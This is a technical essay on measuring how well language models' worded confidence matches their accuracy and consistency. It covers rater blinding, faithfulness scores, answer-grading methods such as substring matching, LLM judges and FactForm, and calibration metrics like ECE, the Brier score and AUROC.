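Some of the examples in the judge's prompt are questionable. In one, the answer is that there is "little chance that anyone other than" a named novelist directed *Mata*. A reader would conclude that the novelist almost certainly did, but the example's score is 0.129, close to the list value for "little chance". The judge's instructions therefore repeat the phrase-list mistake. The prompt also gives the maximum score to a reply that avoids the question, such as "not enough information", whereas Tao and colleagues told their workers to give refusals a zero.

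*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) combines scores from several judge models to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. Combining scores can't correct mistakes that all the judges share, such as reading "possible" as too confident. The method also shows the judges how people rated similar phrases.

### Keeping the rater blind to the right answer

Whoever rates the wording shouldn't see the reference answer or the correctness label, because knowing that an answer is wrong can make the same words sound less sure. Belem and colleagues asked ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, to rate only how sure a speaker was when the speaker called a statement "likely", "doubtful" and so on. Each statement was clearly true or false. Seven models matched human readings fairly well overall, but the models gave higher ratings when the statement was true. People showed the same bias to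 a much smaller degree.

Even a small bias from knowing which answers are correct can ruin a measurement. Suppose a model puts "probably" before each of its 100 answers and gets 60 right. A blind rater scores every answer at 69%, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. That is correct, because the wording doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A rater who knows the labels might score the right answers at 72% and the wrong ones at 64%, which raises the AUROC to 1.0 entirely because of the rater's bias. The average confidence only changes from 69% to 68.8%, so the overconfidence gap would not reveal the bias.

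A confidence rating should depend on an answer's wording, not on whether the answer is correct. The evaluator can easily hide the reference answer from the confidence judge by grading correctness in a separate call and giving the reference answer only to the grader. It is harder to exclude facts that an LLM judge learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses judges instructed to rely only on linguistic cues and no outside knowledge, but the instruction may not remove a bias that the judge can't detect in its own ratings. A safer method is to replace the facts with placeholders, so that the judge reads "the maximum is probably X". To test for the bias, the evaluator can swap a right answer for a wrong one, keep the rest of the wording the same, and check whether the confidence score changes.

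### Faithfulness to the model's own consistency

Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers, while faithfulness measures whether it matches the model's consistency when asked the same question repeatedly. The wording should sound sure if the model gives the same answer every time and express doubt if its answers keep changing.

The measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* It needs two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim. Decisiveness, D, is how sure the claim sounds to a reader. Intrinsic confidence, C, is the model's consistency, in the simplest version the share of new answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. The faithfulness of the claim is

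F = 1 − |D − C|

A model that writes "certainly 8 grams" and repeats 8 grams in all ten new answers gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1, although the answer is dangerously wrong. If it writes "certainly 4 grams", which is correct, but gives 4 grams in only five of the ten, it gets 0.5. Scoring faithfulness doesn't require a reference answer, so a bad answer key can't distort the score.

A plain average of F would favour a model that is consistent on most questions and always sounds certain. Yona and colleagues therefore average F within bands of intrinsic confidence first, then weight the bands equally. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency.

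That baseline applies to a model that always sounds completely certain. By the same formula, a model that sounded 50% sure of everything would score 0.75, even with no connection between its wording and its consistency, because the two would never differ by more than 50 points. A model can therefore score higher just by sounding moderately sure. *MetaFaith* (2025), a large study of models without reasoning, also reports a rank correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, which constant wording can't inflate.

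### The June 2026 study of reasoning models

Gani and colleagues extended the measure to reasoning models. They tested seven open models, including two ordinary chat models for comparison, on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Each set had 756 to 1,000 questions. They split the reasoning into steps at blank lines, and the LLM judge scored how decisive each step was.

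For intrinsic confidence they used three estimates:

- One combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations, and carries doubt from earlier steps forward.
- Another uses only the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens at each point.
- The last has the model continue ten times from the same earlier steps and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step. To save computing, it covers at most 20 steps per answer.

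The table gives results for two of the models on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Faithfulness, activations | Faithfulness, tokens | Faithfulness, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench | 76% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 6% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
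| QwQ-32B, LegalBench | 82% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 11% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded about as sure on questions where its accuracy was 6% as on questions where it was 76%, and its faithfulness hardly changed. Faithfulness is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. But the decisiveness score of 0.68 is an average over the model's reasoning steps, not its confidence in the final answer, so subtracting accuracy from it would not give a proper overconfidence gap.

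Reasoning training made models sound less sure but did not lower their confidence on internal measures. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence estimated from activations rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The retrained model wrote more hesitation and self-correction, so an evaluator who read those words as doubt would have underestimated its internal confidence. Across the main tests, wording was also more often too cautious than too bold when compared with the activation and token estimates.

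Prompts that asked for honest expressions of doubt changed average faithfulness by approximately zero, although similar prompts had helped models without reasoning.

The faithfulness scores are hard to interpret. Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model uses. If that range ran evenly from 50% to 90% across questions, a model that always sounded 70% sure would score 0.9, even though its wording had no connection to its confidence. The token estimate also depends on a scaling constant. The researchers divide the raw number by 8 and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 10 instead would lower most of these confidences by a fifth and change the faithfulness scores, even with the same models and text.

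Over whole answers, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token estimate but only 0.10 with the sampling estimate. Conclusions about whether these models put their uncertainty into words therefore depend heavily on how the evaluator measures that uncertainty. All seven models are well behind the current frontier.

### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff annotated the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

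The five include transparency, which covers communicating uncertainty, citing good sources, acknowledging limitations and separating fact from opinion, but they don't include confidence. A chatbot that hedges well but cites nothing could get the same transparency mark as one that cites well and never hedges, so the mark can't be used as a confidence score. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, another audit of chatbots, marks a repeated false claim as misinformation whether the chatbot states it with authority or adds a caveat.

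The full title of Full Fact's report includes the claim that chatbots have "a confidence problem", and some of the report's findings concern unwarranted certainty. Several models gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it, and some presented outdated information as current. These are confident errors in the everyday sense, but without a confidence level for each answer, nobody can calculate how often such errors occur above a given level.

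The daily repetition is a first step toward measuring faithfulness, since it shows which answers change. Annotators would still have to rate how sure each answer sounds and separate a chatbot's own inconsistency from changes with an outside cause, such as a new model version or a new government policy.

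## Marking the answer: substring matching and its alternatives

An evaluator can't tell whether 90% confidence was too high until a grader has marked the answer right or wrong. For free-text answers, the grader has to accept both "4 g a day" and "eight 500 mg tablets" as matching a reference answer of "4 grams". A common shortcut is substring matching, also called containment, which accepts any reply that contains the text of the reference answer.

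### The algorithm

The grader starts with the model's reply, the reference answer and often a list of aliases, which are other accepted names or spellings. It then follows five steps:

1. Convert all the texts to lower case.
2. Delete the punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the", and any extra spaces.
4. Look for the reference answer, or any alias, as an unbroken run of characters in the reply.
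5. Return 1 (right) if one of them is there and 0 (wrong) if none is.

If the reference answer is "4 grams", the reply "The maximum is 4 grams in 24 hours." becomes "maximum is 4 grams in 24 hours". The grader returns 1 because this text contains "4 grams". It returns 0 for the reply "The maximum is 8 grams".

Substring matching needs no second model, so grading takes almost no compute, and the same reply always gets the same label.

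Inspect, an open-source toolkit for testing models, has a substring matcher called "includes" that is even simpler than the five steps above. According to the source code in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, it converts the reference answer and the reply to lower case, then checks whether the reply contains the answer. It doesn't remove punctuation or articles, or check where words begin and end.

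The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide uses substring matching, which it calls "includes", for a security exercise in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters in a computer system. Substring matching is good enough here because the string has only one spelling and is very unlikely to appear in a wrong answer. For SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, the guide uses a language model as the grader because the answers are free-form text.

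Some researchers also use substring matching for ordinary factual questions. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (*Injecting Falsehoods*, 2025) assume that each question has only one correct answer and reduce that answer to its shortest form. For the capital of Italy, the shortest form is "Rome", so "Rome" and "The capital of Italy is Rome" both count as correct.

### Errors in both directions

Longer or less predictable replies cause two kinds of error: false accepts, where a wrong answer is marked right, and false rejects, where a right answer is marked wrong. The last two examples below are real cases from Feng, Zhang and Chen's *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), and the others are invented.

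| Reference answer | Reply | Error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | "115 mg" | False accept | Word boundaries |
| No | "I don't know" | False accept | Word boundaries |
| Warfarin | "Apixaban, not warfarin" | False accept | Final-answer field |
| Warfarin | "Warfarin, apixaban or rivaroxaban" | False accept | Final-answer field, with exact match |
| 4 grams | "4 grams, but you can safely double that if the pain is bad" | False accept | A grader that reads the whole reply |
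| Acetaminophen | "Paracetamol" | False reject | Alias |
| 1000 mg | "1,000 mg" | False reject if the comma stays in | Removing thousands separators |
| Cleveland, Ohio | "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." | False reject | An up-to-date reference answer |
| Moonee Ponds | "Melbourne" | False reject | A more complete reference list |

A word-boundary rule accepts a match only if it begins and ends at the edge of a word or number. This stops "15 mg" from matching inside "115 mg", and "no" from matching inside "know". But many programs treat a decimal point as an edge, so "5 mg" still matches inside "2.5 mg". Deleting all punctuation is worse, because it turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg" and lets a tenfold dosing error pass. A grader for doses should keep decimal points and remove only the commas between thousands. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* describes a separate Inspect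 scorer called "match", which has an option to compare numbers while ignoring thousands separators and currency signs.

Aliases allow for different names for the same answer, but each one can also match by accident. If "US" is an alias for "United States", converting it to lower case makes it identical to the pronoun in "let us look at the options". Matching only whole words doesn't help here, because "us" is a whole word.

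With a final-answer field, the model must end its reply with a line such as "Final answer: apixaban", and the grader reads only that line. The model can therefore discuss and reject warfarin earlier in its reply without the word counting as its answer. *Return or Revise?* (2026) uses such a field. But a model can still write "warfarin, apixaban or rivaroxaban" on the final line. Exact match, which requires the whole line to equal the reference answer, would reject that list.

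A required field also creates a new kind of false reject. *Return or Revise?* counts malformed and truncated outputs as incorrect, so a correct answer gets no credit if the model leaves out the required line. Inspect has a similar rule for missing answers, but under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, an answer gets no score and drops out of the results if the grading model's verdict is unreadable.

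None of these repairs detects dangerous advice that follows a right answer, and a final-answer field can even hide the advice from the grader. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) put such replies in a separate class, "overinclusive-invalid", for answers that contain the right information along with an unsupported or false claim, and rank it below a partial answer. An evaluator with only the labels "right" and "wrong" must decide in advance which one these replies should get.

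The last two rows of the table show faults in the benchmark. The reference list for Ohio's largest city includes the misspelling "Clevelnad" but not Columbus, which is now larger than Cleveland. One way to find such gaps is to look for answers that many models give but the benchmark marks wrong. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), many models gave the same unlisted synonyms, which turned out to be valid answers.

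### How often each grader is wrong

False rejects are more common than false accepts in the available tests. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues collected two models' short answers to questions from three factual sets, and human annotators judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the incorrect ones. Substring matching rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two incorrect ones. With only 26 incorrect answers, the false-accept rate for substring matching is very uncertain.

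Their main test used 998 answers from EVOUNA, an existing collection of answers from five older systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the reference lists, and a third settled disagreements. This left 272 correct and 112 incorrect answers, which the researchers weighted to represent all 998. For a grader that gives partial credit, the error is the average distance between its score and the correct score of 1 or 0.

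| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on incorrect answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token overlap (F1) | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Substring matching | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM, a trained equivalence model | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS, a trained equivalence model | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
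| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |

Substring matching therefore rejected 28% of the correct answers and accepted 6% of the incorrect ones. Error rates were similar on a different task in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), where an LLM judge and a text-matching program with a list of synonyms each checked 17,722 times whether a note conveyed a given piece of information. If the judge's labels are correct, the program missed about 32% of the information that was present and wrongly marked about 6% of the absent information as present.

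The EVOUNA error rates for correct answers are probably higher than they would be for a model that gets most questions right. By design, about half of the sample consisted of answers labeled wrong in EVOUNA, and roughly 30% of those were factually correct, so the sample has unusually many correct answers that are missing from the reference lists.

Exact match does so badly because chat models often answer in full sentences, and "The capital is Rome" doesn't equal "Rome". It is still useful when it's important to avoid marking wrong answers as correct and the prompt keeps replies short.

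Token overlap, usually reported as F1, gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer is "4 grams in 24 hours". The dangerously wrong reply "The maximum is 8 grams in 24 hours" has seven words after "the" is removed and shares four with the five-word reference, so its F1 is 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67. The correct reply "4 g" shares only the "4", so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 5) = 0.29, less than half the wrong reply's score.

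Yotkova and colleagues tested other word-overlap measures on 7,827 answers ranging from fully correct to contradictory, most of them produced and labelled with the help of a language model. Given two answers of different quality, BLEU scored the better one higher 51.6% of the time and ROUGE-L 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method turns each answer into a statement and uses a small model to test whether that statement and the reference statement imply each other. It reached 77.7%, but had more trouble telling harmless extra detail from false additions.

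Partial scores also need a cutoff to become right-or-wrong labels. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that moving the cutoff could change which method of estimating confidence ranked best.

### LLM judges and their instructions

An LLM judge can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses one because "the FBI", "F.B.I." and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are all valid forms of the same answer.

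Judges still need the reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek V3 graded answers to hard mathematics problems. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the true labels was 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it didn't. In a second test, on science and general knowledge, more than 80% of the errors by leading judges without a reference were wrong answers marked correct.

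The judge's instructions determine what counts as a match. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra detail that doesn't contradict the answer, but rejects a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one. The prompt in *Return or Revise?* gives no credit for answers broader or narrower than the reference. If the reference is "1990" and a model replies "12 March 1990", the first judge would probably accept it and the second might not, even if the date is correct.

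*SAGE-QA* (2026) shows how much the standard can matter. Its questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set in which the answer should come from a given passage. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 888 answers that failed exact match. An LLM judge found that the passage supported 846 of them, but only 315 meant the same as the reference answer. The 846 may not all be correct, because a passage can support an answer that doesn't fully address the question. But a judge that accepts only answers equivalent to the reference would still reject most of the 888, even if it ignored differences in wording.

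LLM judges given a reference answer tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people and an LLM judge graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and agreed on 88.3% of them. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the disagreement came from answers that were factually consistent with the reference but less specific. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% by the judge's grades and 72% by people's, so using the judge's grades would add ten points to the measured overconfidence gap.

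A judge's labels may also vary from run to run, or when the provider updates the model. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses judges from three companies and takes the majority label, though all three may still rely on the same outdated reference answer.

### Multiple choice as a way around the problem

Multiple-choice questions need no judgement about wording, because the grader only has to find the chosen letter in the reply. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* looks for the letter with six text patterns, sends any reply that matches none of them to an LLM judge, and records which method graded each answer.

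But choosing an option is a different task from producing an answer. Chhikara's tests showed that adding options can greatly change how well calibrated a model appears. The options may also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing would be right about 10% of the time. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was right 83% of the time. A model that sees the question may not use these clues, but we can't tell from its score whether it did.

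The same researchers had a model solve hard mathematics problems with and without multiple-choice options. The multiple-choice labels agreed only weakly with the true labels for the free-text answers, scoring 0.26 on the same agreement scale. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without the options. A small LLM judge given the reference answer scored 0.97, so evaluators interested in free-text answers may do better to grade them directly.

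That approach doesn't suit many multiple-choice questions, because they make no sense without their options or have several good answers. Removing those questions cut the researchers' question sets by more than half. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the judge with vague answers or lists.

Liu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions to compare methods of estimating confidence. They remove the options from the question, then insert each one in turn as if the model had written it. Each confidence method scores every inserted answer, and the answer key shows which are correct, so no grader has to interpret any text. The researchers acknowledge that the inserted answers may not resemble what the model would have written. This test can show whether a confidence estimate separates right options from wrong ones, but not how overconfident a model is in its own answers.

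### FactForm: checking the answer against evidence

Better matching can't correct a wrong reference answer. Feng and colleagues therefore built FactForm, a grader that looks for outside evidence when an answer doesn't match the reference. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads only the question and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia.
2. A second call turns the passages found into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question. The model never sees the answer at this stage, so the answer can't influence the evidence.
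3. An LLM judge reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed options.
4. A program converts the form into a score.

| What the form records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates without a choice | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference answer | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
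| Note is silent; answer is less precise than the reference | 0.85 |
| Note is silent; answer gives only some of the items requested | 0.6 |
| Note is silent; answer differs from the reference, and the judge believes it is right / is unsure / believes it is wrong | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

If the answer also makes a false statement about the very thing the question asks, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The result is *B*. The judge separately estimates the probability, *h*, that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. The final score is

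s = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*

The reply "4 grams, but you can safely double that if the pain is bad" matches the reference, so it starts at 1. If the judge marks the second half as a false statement about the dose, *B* falls to 0.25. With *h* at 0.05, the final score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.23, whereas substring matching would have given the reply 1.

On the EVOUNA answers, FactForm's error was 0.082 on correct answers and 0.073 on incorrect ones. The average, 0.077, was lower than any other grader's in the test. The improvement came from accepting more correct answers, but on incorrect answers its error was almost three times that of the right-or-wrong LLM judge.

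About half of the improvement over ordinary LLM judges seems to come from the evidence. Giving the three judges FactForm's notes lowered their average errors from 0.112–0.116 to 0.095–0.097.

The result is fairly robust to disputes about the facts. The two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers, but FactForm had a lower average error than the right-or-wrong judge whichever annotator's labels the researchers used for all the disputed answers. They had also fixed the method and the criteria for success before collecting the labels.

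FactForm has several limits:

- **Good references.** On answers that EVOUNA's labels marked correct, the right-or-wrong judge had a lower average error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. If a benchmark's references are complete and current, the evidence may not be worth the extra cost.
- **Bad evidence.** Asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale, one system answered 9. The reference was 8, but a loosely worded note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm accepted the wrong answer.
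- **Overly literal reading.** For the team nicknamed the Black Caps, FactForm rejected "New Zealand Cricket" because the reference named the national cricket team. The annotators accepted the answer.
- **Choice of judge.** The main results use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a slightly higher average error than the ordinary judges on the 285 answers that all of them scored, though the difference was not statistically significant.
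- **Cost.** FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as an ordinary LLM judge.

The test also covered only short trivia answers in English, with Wikipedia as the sole source of evidence. It doesn't show how well FactForm would grade a long medical or legal reply.

### Why another audit found few grading errors

A September 2026 audit by Xi and colleagues seems to contradict these error rates. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to extract a short answer from each reply and compare it with the reference. To check its grading, they used string matching to flag 34 of 200 graded answers as suspicious, then reviewed those and ten others by hand. They found one grading error, in which the model treated two South African football stadiums as the same place.

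String matching flagged 19 of the grades as suspicious, but 18 of those grades were correct. Most involved aliases, more specific answers or answers that overlapped with the reference. A string-matching grader could have marked many of these answers wrong.

In a second check, the researchers sampled 500 answers from TriviaQA and reviewed the 214 that did not exactly match a reference answer or alias. They confirmed the grade for 210. Of the other four, one was a clear error, two were borderline, and one was a reply of "I don't know" that the grader had marked incorrect.

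The type of grader explains part of the difference. Xi and colleagues audited an LLM judge working on short extracted answers, so their result is not evidence for substring matching. The closest comparison in the EVOUNA test is the right-or-wrong LLM judge, which still rejected about 20% of correct answers.

The rest probably comes mainly from what the human reviewers could see. Xi and colleagues had reviewers compare each grade with the question, the reference answer and the grader's reasons. The annotators in the EVOUNA test saw only the question and the model's answer, and looked up the facts. If the reference answer is Cleveland and a model answers Columbus, a reviewer who relies on the reference will agree that the model is wrong, while an annotator who checks the population figures will mark it right. Reviewers who see the reference are less likely to look for faults in it, though they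 can still catch some. Xi and colleagues found one correct answer that the grader had rejected because the reference was defective.

The EVOUNA sample also contained far more answers that were wrong according to the references. In their less skewed development data, Feng and colleagues counted 71 errors among 624 answers that an LLM judge had marked right or wrong. In 66 of these, the judge rejected a correct answer, mostly because the references were incomplete.

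The two studies are therefore compatible. A good LLM judge usually applies a reference answer correctly, but the reference itself may be wrong or incomplete. To catch errors in both the judging and the reference, an audit should have annotators check the facts before they see the reference. It should also include answers that match the reference, which Xi and colleagues left out of their second check. In the EVOUNA sample, about 4% of the answers that the reference-based labels marked correct were factually wrong.

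## Combining confidence and correctness into a score

Once every answer has a confidence and a correctness label, the evaluator can combine them in several ways, and a model that looks poor on one measure can look perfect on another. A test of ten questions is small enough to show why. Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
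| 60% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

In the formulas below, *n* is the number of answers, *c* is the confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1), and *y* is the answer's correctness label (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

### Six measures on ten answers

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

gap = (sum of *c*) / *n* − (sum of *y*) / *n*

Mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.78 and accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.18, or 18 percentage points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. Because the gap compares two averages, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

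Expected calibration error (ECE) limits this cancelling. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, finds how far confidence is from accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / *n*) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The 90% bin is off by 0.233 and the 60% bin by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.18. This equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy because the model is overconfident in both bins. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, the ECE is larger than the gap. On LifeEval, a set of life-expectancy questions that Michael and colleagues wrote, Claude Sonnet 3.7's mean confidence was only about 1 point below its accuracy, but its ECE was 4 points.

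Some evaluators square the distances, average them and take the square root. This root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is 0.19 here. It is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins, so comparing one model's ECE with another's RMS error can be misleading.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

Brier score = sum of (*c* − *y*)² / *n*

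A correct answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.1² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.70. Dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.27. The two wrong answers at 90% account for more than half of the total.

Log loss uses a logarithm instead of a square:

log loss = −(sum of ln *q*) / *n*

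Here *q* is *c* for a right answer and 1 − *c* for a wrong one. A wrong answer adds 2.3 to the sum at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%. Under the Brier score, the same errors add 0.81, 0.98 and 1. Models often state 100%, so an evaluator who uses log loss has to cap the confidences, and the choice of cap can then largely determine the result. A wrong answer at 100% adds 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 9.2 with a cap of 99.99%.

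AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 of them, the two are tied in 12, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 6) / 24 = 0.58, a little better than chance.

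The confident-error rate is the share of answers that are wrong and have confidence at or above a chosen level:

confident-error rate = (wrong answers with *c* at or above the level) / *n*

At the 90% level, the rate is two in ten, or 20%. An evaluator could also divide those two wrong answers by the six answers given at 90%, which gives 33%, or by all four wrong answers, which gives 50%. All three figures are reasonable, but readers need to know which one is reported.

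### The same answers at 60% confidence

Suppose the model gives the same ten answers but puts 60% on each. Sixty per cent of them are right, so the gap and the ECE both fall to zero, but the confidence can no longer help find the four errors. The table also includes a model that puts 67% on the first six answers and 50% on the other four, matching each group's actual accuracy.

| Measure | 90% and 60% | 60% throughout | 67% and 50% | Use it to find out |
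|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | Whether confidence is too high or too low on average |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | How far a stated confidence is from the accuracy of answers at that level |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | How good the confidences are as probabilities, all things considered |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Whether right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones |
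| Confident errors, 90% level | 2 in 10 | 0 | 0 | How often a reader will meet a wrong answer that looks safe |

Log loss serves the same purpose as the Brier score but penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. The Behavioral Alignment Score in Wu and colleagues' comparison has a similarly heavy penalty.

It may seem odd that the Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.24 when the confidence loses all its information. The score has three parts:

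Brier score = calibration penalty − discrimination credit + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The calibration penalty is the square of the RMS calibration error, 0.037 for the original answers. The discrimination credit is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is 0.007. The last part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Putting 60% on everything removes the penalty and the credit together, and the penalty was larger. The original confidences contained very little information to lose. (The formula is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence.)

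The last part also makes Brier scores hard to compare across tests. A model that gets 95% of easy questions right and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.05. If the same model gets 60% of harder questions right and always states 60% confidence, its score is 0.24. Both times the model is perfectly calibrated and its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the whole difference comes from the questions. The Brier score is a good single figure when models answer the same set of questions, but I would still want accuracy, ECE and AUROC beside it.

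### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the real probability that its answer is right. Call that probability *p*. If the model states *c*, its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when *c* equals *p*. Stating a confidence above or below *p* therefore makes the expected score worse. The same is true for log loss.

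Some natural-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose an evaluator uses the plain distance between confidence and label as the penalty, without squaring it. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 100% gives only 0.40. Training a model on this score would therefore teach it to exaggerate.

None of the other measures in the table is a proper scoring rule either. A model can bring its ECE to zero by always stating its average accuracy, and its confident-error rate to zero by always stating a confidence below the chosen level. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. These measures are fine for describing a model but risky as targets. Training on human feedback is known to often spoil the calibration of a model's token probabilities, which Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning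 about Uncertainty*, attribute to the training objective not being a proper scoring rule.

### Bins and small tests

The ECE depends on where the evaluator puts the bin edges. Suppose a model gives 81% confidence to 100 answers, of which 71 are right, and 89% to another 100, of which 99 are right. It is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 points in the second. If one bin runs from 80% to 90%, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, and the ECE is zero. With bins five points wide, the ECE is 10 points.

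Michael and colleagues used ten equal-width bins and an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, which keeps claims of certainty separate from answers at, say, 92%.

Narrow bins can also be a problem because they may hold very few answers. Mei and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, and note that this bin usually holds only one or a few answers. The error fell when their models reasoned for longer. They attribute the drop to stray answers moving into fuller bins, a change that users would be unlikely to notice.

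Sampling error matters most on tests that experts write by hand, since these are expensive and therefore short. Suppose pharmacists write 50 questions, and a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at each of five confidence levels: 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. By chance, the number of right answers in each bin will be somewhat above or below the expected number. The ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so they don't cancel out. On average, this model would have an ECE of about 10 points on 50 questions and about 2 points on 1,000. A perfectly calibrated model that put 75% on all 50 answers would average only about 5 points, because all its answers fall in one bin. A short test can therefore favour the less informative model.

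For the accuracy in one bin, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, use the standard approximation for a 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the accuracy in the bin and *n* is the number of answers in it. If 8 out of 10 answers are right, the margin is 25 points either way. One of their graphs omits bins with fewer than 30 answers, but even with 30 answers and an accuracy of 70%, the margin is 16 points. The approximation also fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Ten right answers out of ten give a margin of zero, although a model that is right 75% of the time will get all ten right in about one bin out of 18.

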